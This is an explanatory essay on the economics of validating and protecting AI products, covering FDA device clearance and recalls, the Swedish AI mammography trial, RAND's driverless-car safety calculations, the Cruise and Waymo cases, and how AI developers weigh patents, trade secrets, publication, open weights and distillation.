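Makers of medical devices and driverless cars now sell AI systems. They need a regulator's permission for much of what they sell, and outsiders can count their failures using records of recalls and crashes. Their experience shows how much validation companies pay for when regulators require it and when they don't.

### Clearance by similarity

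Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but does not have to recruit patients and track their outcomes. A maker of a novel device can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

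*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence carry over from one device to the next. If the first device entered the market without a trial, a second can enter as equivalent to the first, and a third as equivalent to the second, without anyone testing any of them on patients. Radiology accounts for 78 percent of the 1,357 devices, so most of them help doctors read scans.

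A trial under this system costs the maker money and delays sales by months, and the law does not require one. It can also help competitors, who can skip their own trials by citing the tested device as similar to theirs. The maker therefore has to justify the trial by the recalls it would prevent or the customers it would attract.

### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

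Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those their makers had tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. Recalled devices tested on existing data, the cheaper method, averaged about as few recalls as those tested in a trial, but there were too few devices to show which method is better value.

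Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high as those of private companies. Of the recalled devices from smaller public companies, 97 percent had no reported validation, compared with 40 percent of those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing public companies to launch faster.

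The study can't show that missing validation or pressure from investors caused the recalls. A device is recalled only if somebody notices the fault, and public companies probably have more staff who handle complaints and more devices in use, which the analysis does not adjust for. Companies that run trials may also be more careful in other ways, and some may have run tests that the FDA's public summaries leave out. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

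Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices that lacked information on clinical studies. Their sample of 903 devices came from the same regulator, so it probably overlaps heavily with the first sample, and their result adds less evidence than a study of another country would.

Even if validation caused the whole difference, it might not pay for itself. Suppose a validated device has a 4 percent chance of a recall. An unvalidated device, with odds 2.8 times as high, would have a chance of about 10.4 percent. A $5 million trial would break even only if a recall cost the company about $78 million. Many software recalls end with an update, which costs far less.

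### The cost of going first

High-risk devices such as coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, face a stricter test and usually need full FDA approval based on clinical evidence. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first device of its kind spent 34 percent longer in this process, or 7.2 months, than the devices that followed it. This implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones.

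Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that the delay costs $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Smaller private companies made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the pioneering ones. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, and approval became faster once the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Pioneers therefore seem to pay for the time the regulator takes to learn what evidence to ask for, and their rivals benefit. If Congress required approval for advanced AI models, the first developer to submit a new kind of system could face the same cost unless the government had already published its tests.

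A strict regulator also keeps some products out. An LSE summary of research on stents reports that European doctors could choose from 39 models and American doctors from 11. Europe often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial, while the FDA required a large randomised one. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe almost a year earlier, but with less evidence of how well they worked. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) weighed the delay and lost choice against the better information. In their model, the American requirements were close to the best policy, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

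Parker Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA had deregulated and found evidence for lighter rules. According to a 2023 brief from the Cato Institute, which generally favours deregulation, innovation increased and products became safer. Rogers's explanation is that makers took more care because deregulation exposed them to more lawsuits. This is compatible with the stent study, because stents are among the riskiest devices and lawsuits can replace regulation only where victims can identify the fault and the maker can pay.

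### Two trials and who pays for them

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening produced the kind of evidence that the 510(k) route does not require. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

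The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that a screening missed. The AI group had 82 such cancers, 12 percent fewer than the other group's 93. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between counts of this size, so even 106,000 women were too few to show whether the improvement was real.

The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and a government research fund paid for the trial. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, therefore gained evidence it could use in sales without paying for the trial. This arrangement makes sense because the result is useful to every country that is short of radiologists, and a single software company could not charge them all for it. The trial also needed a health system that could randomise its patients and wait almost five years for the full results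 after enrolment began in 2021.

Insilico Medicine is running its own Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with the help of AI. It gave the first patient a dose in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well. An earlier trial had only 71 patients. A new drug cannot be approved just because it is similar to an old one, so Insilico cannot sell rentosertib until it has shown that the drug works.

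This requirement changes the investment inequality because Insilico gains all of the drug's future revenue from the trial, while a maker whose device the FDA has already cleared gains only the extra sales that better evidence brings.

### Whether insurers pay more for validated tools

Insurers sometimes require evidence before they pay for a tool, but better evidence does not reliably bring a higher price. In 2020, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to temporarily pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for Viz.ai's stroke software, after accepting evidence that it got patients treated sooner. Insurers don't pay separately for most AI devices, so hospitals buy them out of their general budgets and may care more about saving staff time than about trial evidence.

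Where a permanent payment exists, competitors can share it. American doctors can bill insurers when software checks a photograph of the eye for damage from diabetes. The first such product was tested in a trial of 900 patients before the FDA authorised it in 2018. The billing code describes the service, not the brand, so doctors can bill the same fee for rival products authorised later, and the first company's trial helped create a market for them.

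Patients may also pay directly. RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, charged women $40 to add AI to a mammogram, and reported in 2024 that 36 percent had chosen it. Doctors found 43 percent more cancers per woman in that group than among the others. RadNet's researchers attributed only about half of the difference to the AI, because women at higher risk were more likely to pay. If a company advertised the full 43 percent as the benefit of its product, a randomised trial could easily contradict the claim.

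### How many miles would prove a car safe

Developers of driverless cars face a harder measurement problem, because the accidents that matter most are rare. In 2013, American drivers covered nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

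By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, *n* miles without a death support the claim that the death rate is below 3 ÷ *n* per mile. Supporting the claim that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would therefore take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At an assumed $4 a mile for the car and a safety driver, the test would cost $1.1 billion.

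That figure is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would show that the cars were no worse on that measure. A company can afford to test for common harms before it launches, but it will learn about the rarest ones mostly after customers start using the product.

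### What waiting costs in lives

Kalra and her colleague David Groves then asked how safe the cars should be before the public can use them. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), they used a computer model of road deaths to compare policies. In one scenario, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve with experience and are about 90 percent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, the cars reach the public only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and save 580,000.

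Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves modeled, mainly because it started saving lives 20 years sooner. They also assumed that driverless cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulations and small fleets, a delay would cause fewer additional deaths.

By the statistical test in Kalra's own 2016 report, a fleet that was 10 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 22 billion miles to show it through deaths alone. Over that distance, people would cause about 243 deaths and the cars about 219, a difference just large enough to rule out chance. A regulator who wanted to allow cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer would therefore have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and simulations, and trust that fatal crashes follow the same pattern.

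Kalra also warns that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. She puts the sensible threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time and says this did not influence the work.

### Waymo and Cruise

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) controlled, suffered that kind of backlash in 2023. Its main rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

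GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise between 2016 and 2024. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026. Neither Cruise nor Waymo published how much of its money went to validation, so these totals can't show which of them tested more thoroughly.

Cruise expanded faster than Waymo. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in early 2022 and was running or testing cars in more than a dozen cities by the autumn of 2023. GM had told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030.

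Few test plans would have included the sequence of events in a driverless Cruise car's crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The day after the crash, Cruise staff showed regulators a video of it but did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that they had intended the video to reveal the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive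 resigned and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities and reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. It lost more by losing permission to operate, a loss that an estimate of liability covering only fines and damages would have missed. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Cruise was already losing billions of dollars, so GM might have given up anyway, but more than a year without a driverless service greatly weakened the case for continuing.

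None of this proves that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 89 for Waymo and 50 for Cruise, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to turn its count into a rate.

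### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo publishes its mileage, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that its driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, which is close to the IIHS result. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the figures are weak evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would have had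 only about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 national rate.

Waymo needed six years of carrying paying customers to collect this evidence, so it could not have shown a regulator the evidence before launch. The comparison is also limited because the rates for human drivers exclude freeways and, according to Quartz (2026), the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Three cars later entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco, and California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the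 incidents near the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries, but it stopped freeway driving everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where it had offered freeway trips. Federal investigators are also checking whether a 2025 software fix stopped the cars from illegally passing school buses, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

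A good average can therefore hide a particular fault, and a repair needs its own test. Suppose the invented company repairs every fault its test finds and releases the model without testing the repair, and one repair in four fails. Its expected profit from testing first falls from $66 million to $48 million, which is less than the $60 million it would expect from releasing now.

California's freeway ban also cost Waymo much less than the 2023 suspension cost Cruise, because Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. A regulator that can restrict one use of a product has less need to choose between ignoring a fault and shutting down the business.

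### How far the lessons reach

The Swedish trial could give a clear answer because the software performed one task. A general-purpose model may write a contract in one conversation and discuss chest pain in the next, so no single trial covers everything customers use it for. The FDA regulates products according to the use their makers intend, so a chatbot sold for general conversation can answer medical questions without clearance. Its developer can still face lawsuits over the answers, as OpenAI does.

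Collecting enough cases is easier for chatbots than for cars. A service that answers a billion requests a day passes 275 million in under seven hours. But a car crash leaves damage and often a police report, while a user who follows bad advice may never connect it with the harm or tell the developer. Chatbot developers also have no baseline like the human driver's crash rate. To judge a chatbot's medical answers, they would need to know how often people are harmed when they instead ask a friend, search the web or do nothing.

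Time is another obstacle. AI companies release several models a year, so by the time a five-year trial ended, the model it tested would no longer be on sale. Developers will be tempted to argue that a new model is similar enough to the last one to inherit its test results. The 510(k) route shows that if the first product was never properly tested, later ones can reach the market without proper testing too. A new model may also have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked.

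Insilico has a reason to pay for a trial that makers of most AI devices can skip, because a regulator must approve its drugs before they can be sold, and its rivals face the same requirement. Most AI developers have no permit to lose, so they largely don't face the threat that mattered most to Cruise. A developer can still create some of the conditions that make validation worth paying for by selling a model for a defined task. A travel agency, for example, can count how often a chatbot misstates its cancellation terms, compare that with its own staff, and write the permitted error rate into the contract. This method does not work for misuse such as help with a biological weapon, because a single failure could be a catastrophe and nobody can wait for enough cases to calculate a rate.

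## Patents, trade secrets and open publication

A company earns more from its research if rivals can't use the results for free. The maker of the first software for checking eye photographs paid for a trial that helped later rivals sell their own products. An AI developer that invents a better training method may also end up helping its rivals. It can patent the method, keep it secret or publish it, and its choice affects how much it should count as "value of the knowledge" in the investment inequality.

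### What each choice protects

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years from the filing date, even if they later invent the same thing independently. In return, the owner has to explain the invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, often before they decide whether to grant the patent.

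A trade secret needs no registration and has no expiry date. A company must take reasonable steps to protect it, such as limiting who can read the code, and can then sue anyone who steals it. But the company has no claim against a rival that discovers the method independently or works it out by studying the product.

A company that publishes a method gives up exclusivity unless it has also applied for a patent. But publication stops others from patenting the same method later, because an invention has to be new to be patented. It can also attract researchers who want credit for their work, and help to set a standard. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it, which gave software makers more reason to build connections that Anthropic's model, Claude, could also use.

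| | Patent | Trade secret | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Legal fees, and often millions of dollars for a lawsuit | Security, and less exchange with outside researchers | Lost exclusivity |
| Delay before it takes effect | Often two years or more | None | None |
| What ends the protection | Expiry, or a court ruling that the patent is invalid | A leak, rediscovery or reverse engineering | Nothing, since others can never patent what is already public |
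| If copying is hard to detect | The patent is hard to enforce | Theft is hard to prove | It makes no difference |
| If the invention is soon obsolete | The patent may arrive too late | A short-lived secret may be enough | The company gives up little |

A simple calculation shows how much speed matters. Let P be the yearly profit from keeping an invention exclusive, *r* the discount rate, *o* the yearly rate at which such inventions become obsolete and *h* the yearly rate at which rivals discover them. Then

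**value of a secret = P ÷ (r + o + h)**

Suppose the invented company finds a training method that saves it $20 million a year. Such methods last two years on average before something better replaces them (o = 0.5), and rivals also take two years on average to discover them (h = 0.5). At a discount rate of 10 percent, the secret is worth $18.2 million.

A patent protects the company only after *g* years, when the patent office grants it. Let *e* be the share of the profit it then preserves, allowing for copying that nobody detects and for courts that may reject the patent. For an invention that becomes obsolete long before the patent expires,

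**value of a patent = e × P × exp(−(r + o) × g) ÷ (r + o)**

With a two-year wait, even a perfectly enforced patent is worth only $10.0 million. The company can combine patenting with secrecy by filing an application and keeping the method secret for the 18 months before the patent office publishes it. Those months of secrecy are worth $14.7 million, so the combination beats secrecy alone if *e* is above about 35 percent. That is a lot to expect for a training method, because the company can't see how rivals train models on their private servers.

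The result is very different for a drug. Suppose it also earns $20 million a year and stays useful for 20 years on average, but rival chemists can work out its formula in about six months. As a secret, it would be worth $9 million. A patent with 12 years left would be worth up to $111 million, so patenting would be better even if the patent preserved only a tenth of the profit.

### Why large inventions may stay secret

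The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why markets tend to produce too little research. One reason is spillovers, and another is that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge an idea's worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. A patent lets the inventor show the idea to buyers without giving away the right to use it.

In *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), Anton and Yao studied what inventors do when patents give only limited protection. In their model, disclosing part of an invention shows a rival how strong the inventor is, which may discourage the rival from competing hard, but it also helps the rival copy the invention. Inventors patent small advances and disclose them fully, because copying them isn't worth the risk of damages to a rival. They disclose part of a medium-sized advance and accept that the rival will copy it and may have to pay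 damages. They protect the largest advances mainly through secrecy, because the damages a court might award are small compared with what a rival would gain by copying.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a survey of managers at 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, they considered secrecy effective for 51 percent of their product inventions, being first to market for 53 percent, and patents for 35 percent. They considered patents effective for 23 percent of new production processes, which, like AI training methods, outsiders rarely see. The survey dates from 1994, however, and covers no AI developers.

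Many of the companies patented anyway. Besides preventing copying, they wanted to stop rivals from patenting related inventions and to have something to bargain with if a rival sued. A patent can therefore be worth its cost even if the owner never enforces it.

More recent evidence suggests that companies publish less when rivals benefit. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, used patent citations to scientific papers to study American companies. When a patent cites a company's paper, the patent's owner, whether the company itself or a rival, is probably using the research. In the paper's 2020 version, which covers 3,807 companies from 1980 to 2015, Arora and colleagues estimate that for a typical company, each extra citation by its own patents is associated with 0.33 more papers a year, and each extra citation by a rival's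 patents with 0.21 fewer. A company whose research attracts two rival citations for each of its own would therefore tend to publish slightly less.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that rivals' use causes the decline, although the result held when they used differences in state tax credits to isolate changes in rivals' patenting. The result is also hard to apply to AI because the study measures research by counting papers. A company that kept all its scientists but stopped publishing would look the same as one that closed its laboratory. AI companies have been hiring researchers quickly, so a fall in their publications would more likely mean secrecy than less research.

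### Which AI inventions American law lets companies patent

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, which is a problem for AI because its methods are largely mathematics. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a court first asks whether a patent is directed to an abstract idea or something else that the law excludes. If so, the court asks whether the patent adds an inventive concept beyond what is excluded. A patent on running a familiar business practice on an ordinary computer fails this test.

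In April 2025, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied the test to machine learning for the first time. Recentive Analytics had patented ways of using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes, and had sued Fox for infringement. The court ruled that using generic machine learning in a particular setting is not enough to qualify for a patent, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). By that standard, a patent on using an ordinary language model to answer travellers' questions about cancellation terms would probably fail. But the court acknowledged that machine learning may lead to technological improvements that do qualify, according to Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the case in December 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s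 Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

The US patent office has become more welcoming to AI patents. In September 2025, a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, reversed the appeal board's decision to reject a Google application as too abstract, in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The panel called the rejection "troubling" because of AI's importance to the United States, according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025).

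The invention helps a model learn a second task without forgetting the first. It measures how important each of the model's parameters is to the first task, then protects the important ones during further training. Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math* explains that the claims qualified because they put a mathematical concept to practical use by improving how the model itself works.

Google did not get its patent from that decision, because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* points this out. DeepMind researchers had published a well-known method of this kind in 2017, so others in the field could read about it for eight years while the legal argument continued.

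The USPTO made the decision binding on its staff in November 2025 and added it to the examiners' manual. It described the update as consistent with existing guidance, but lawyers noticed a change. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reports that the office has treated AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. Eadan (2026), in *A New Era in AI Patent Eligibility*, says companies now have a clearer guide to drafting applications.

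The patent office's new guidance makes a developer more likely to get a patent, but it does not bind the courts, which still follow *Alice* and *Recentive*. It may therefore do much less for the developer's chances of winning a lawsuit with that patent.

A patent also requires a human inventor. The Federal Circuit ruled in 2022, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, that an AI system cannot be one. In November 2025 the patent office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions with a simpler approach that treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person must still have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete invention. A researcher who asks an AI agent for a faster training method and simply accepts what it produces may not qualify as the inventor. As agents do more of the research at AI companies, the companies may be unable to patent a growing share of the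 results and would have to keep them secret or publish them.

### How Google published and patented the transformer

The best-known test of these choices is the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. Earlier language models usually processed text one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer uses a technique called attention to relate all the words in a passage to one another, and chips can do much of that work in parallel.

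Google filed its first patent application for the Transformer design on May 23, 2017, 20 days before its researchers posted their paper on it, *Attention Is All You Need*. The order mattered because European law generally requires inventors to file before they publish, while American law gives them a year afterward. Google then promoted the design to other researchers. In *Transformer*, a post on the company's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) reported that the design beat earlier ones at translation.

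One of the resulting patents, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), describes a network with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Besides translation, its listed uses include summarising text, answering questions, describing images and suggesting medical treatments. The list shows that the inventors thought of the transformer as more than a translation tool, but it doesn't show that Google foresaw ChatGPT, because patent lawyers like to list every use they can think of.

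*Is the current legal situation with patents different?*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that Google's original patent does not cover OpenAI's GPT models because they use only a decoder. That may be right, but Google later obtained other patents with "decoder-only" in the title. The patent database Trea's page for the inventor *Ryan Sepassi* lists grants in January 2023 and January 2024, and Patent Leaderboard's page for *Etienne Pot* lists another from July 2025. Whether a particular model infringes these patents depends on the wording of their claims.

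Google is not known to have sued anyone over these patents. It may have agreed private licences, which companies often don't announce. It also has reasons to avoid court. OpenAI's partner Microsoft owns a huge number of patents and could countersue. A judge might find the claims too abstract, or obvious given earlier work on attention, some of it from 2014. Google also profits from companies that use transformers. It owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 and sells it computing power, so a ruling that frightened off Anthropic's customers would hurt Google too.

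By publishing the transformer design, Google gained years of free improvements from outside researchers and a stronger reputation among people it wanted to hire. It used a transformer in its search engine from 2019. But it gave up the chance at exclusive use of the design, and in late 2022 ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers into declaring a "code red". Fortune (2026) describes Google's effort to catch up since then as only partly successful. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and pushed OpenAI to declare its own code red, but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind again.

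Publishing the 2017 transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", probably hurt Google less than delaying the release of its chatbots did. ChatGPT appeared more than five years after the paper, and by 2020 Google had working chatbots of its own that it chose not to release, partly because of concerns about safety and its reputation. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left in 2021 after Google declined to release one of these chatbots, and co-founded Character.AI.

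Secrecy might not have lasted long either. Other researchers were already close, as the earlier work on attention shows, and all eight inventors eventually left Google. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Shazeer left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. Google keeps its patents when inventors leave, but much of the knowledge about how to use an invention well goes with them.

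### Publishing less

Google has since become more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a passage in which one researcher could not imagine Google releasing the transformer papers now. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

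A six-month embargo is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. For the hypothetical company's training method, it would preserve about $7.7 million of the secret's $18.2 million value. If rivals needed only three months on average to discover the method, the secret would be worth $4.3 million, and the embargo would preserve 90 percent of that. A company therefore gives up less by publishing after six months when rivals are likely to discover the method sooner.

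OpenAI left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, since either alone would have justified the same omissions.

Secrecy can make it harder to hire and keep scientists. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the new publication rules. But the staff Nolan interviewed also mentioned large pay offers, shares in rivals that were about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep most of their work on improving models secret, and both were growing much faster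 than DeepMind. The rules may have driven away some people who joined to do open-ended science, but secrecy alone can't explain where they went.

Many secrets also leak when employees leave. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a company there can forbid departing employees to take files, but they can still join a competitor knowing which experiments failed.

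Trade secret theft is easiest to prove when someone has taken documents. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, accusing a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files on driverless cars before leaving. Uber settled during the trial for shares worth about $245 million. Without the download records, Waymo would have had to prove that Uber's engineers had used its secrets rather than just their own experience.

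### Open weights as a business strategy

A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret. Anyone can then run the model without paying the developer, so publishing the weights makes sense mainly for a company that earns its money in other ways. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing its Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

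Free models can raise demand for chips, cloud computing or advertising in the same way that free recipes can sell ovens. A company that ignores the public effects should publish a model's weights if

**extra profit from other products > lost profit from the model + cost of losing control**

If the hypothetical company tests its model first, losing control adds no cost, because only one period of sales is left. The company could still lose sales to free copies. If they took 40 percent of the $90 million it expects to earn from selling a safe model in that period, its other products would need to bring in at least $36 million more to make up the loss.

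Some developers have moved away from open weights as their models became more valuable. A year after that defence of open models, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. The Chinese company Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but withheld the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025. OpenAI moved slightly the other way in August 2025 by releasing two open-weight models weaker than its best. All three choices fit a strategy of giving away models to attract developers while charging for the best one, though safety would also give a company more reason to withhold its most capable model.

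### How distillation gets around secrecy

A company that keeps its weights secret still has to show customers its model's answers. Rivals can train their own model on those answers, a method called *distillation*. This lets them imitate the original model without knowing how the company built it.

Distillation can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then spent under $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on them. The new model, Alpaca, followed instructions much like the OpenAI model. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published two months later, found that such copies learned the original's style better than its knowledge, so they sounded confident but often got facts wrong.

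Later work showed that distillation can transfer more than style. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its R1 model, and the small models became much better at mathematics. They already had considerable general knowledge, so they mostly had to learn how to use it.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the answers would have cost about $480,000. That is far less than the cost of the research behind them, although a rival still needs a strong model of its own and the computing power to train it.

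The law offers AI companies weak protection against copying. American trade secret law allows people to study a product they obtained honestly, and Claude's answers are not secret from the customer who receives them. A patent on a training method doesn't cover a rival that uses a different method. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but a contract is hard to enforce against someone in another country who uses a false account.

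Developers therefore rely on technical defences, such as blocking accounts that send suspicious patterns of requests. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Such measures can inconvenience honest customers and make it harder for them to check the model's work. They slow copying but don't stop it, so distillation still raises *h* in the formula for the value of a secret. If distillation cut the average time to discovery from two years to six months, the invented company's $18.2 million secret would be worth $7.7 million. This applies to secrets that show in a model's answers, but a method that only makes training cheaper is much harder to distil.

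### How much patents matter to frontier developers

The number of AI patents has grown rapidly, but the companies with the most patents often do not have the best models. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counts about 122,500 AI patents granted worldwide in 2023, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010, and attributes about 70 percent of the 2023 total to China. The World Intellectual Property Organization found that Tencent had about 2,070 generative AI inventions with published patent filings from 2014 to 2023, while Google's parent company had about 440.

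PatentVest, a firm that sells patent services, estimates that Anthropic owns about 17 patent families (groups of patents on the same invention) and originally filed only about one of them itself. The count would miss any recent applications because of the 18-month delay before publication. Anthropic's revenue has still grown quickly, so a company can succeed in this market without a large patent collection.

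OpenAI has filed for patents more actively. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that the company had spent two years applying for patents on the main uses of ChatGPT, despite its reputation for relying on secrecy. Anyone who uses a competing product can see these features, so copying is easier to detect than it would be for a training method. The *Recentive* decision may make some of these patents harder to defend.

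In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, except against anyone who threatens it with a claim, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms it. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) criticises the breadth of these exceptions, and Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, suspects that the pledge may be more public relations than commitment.

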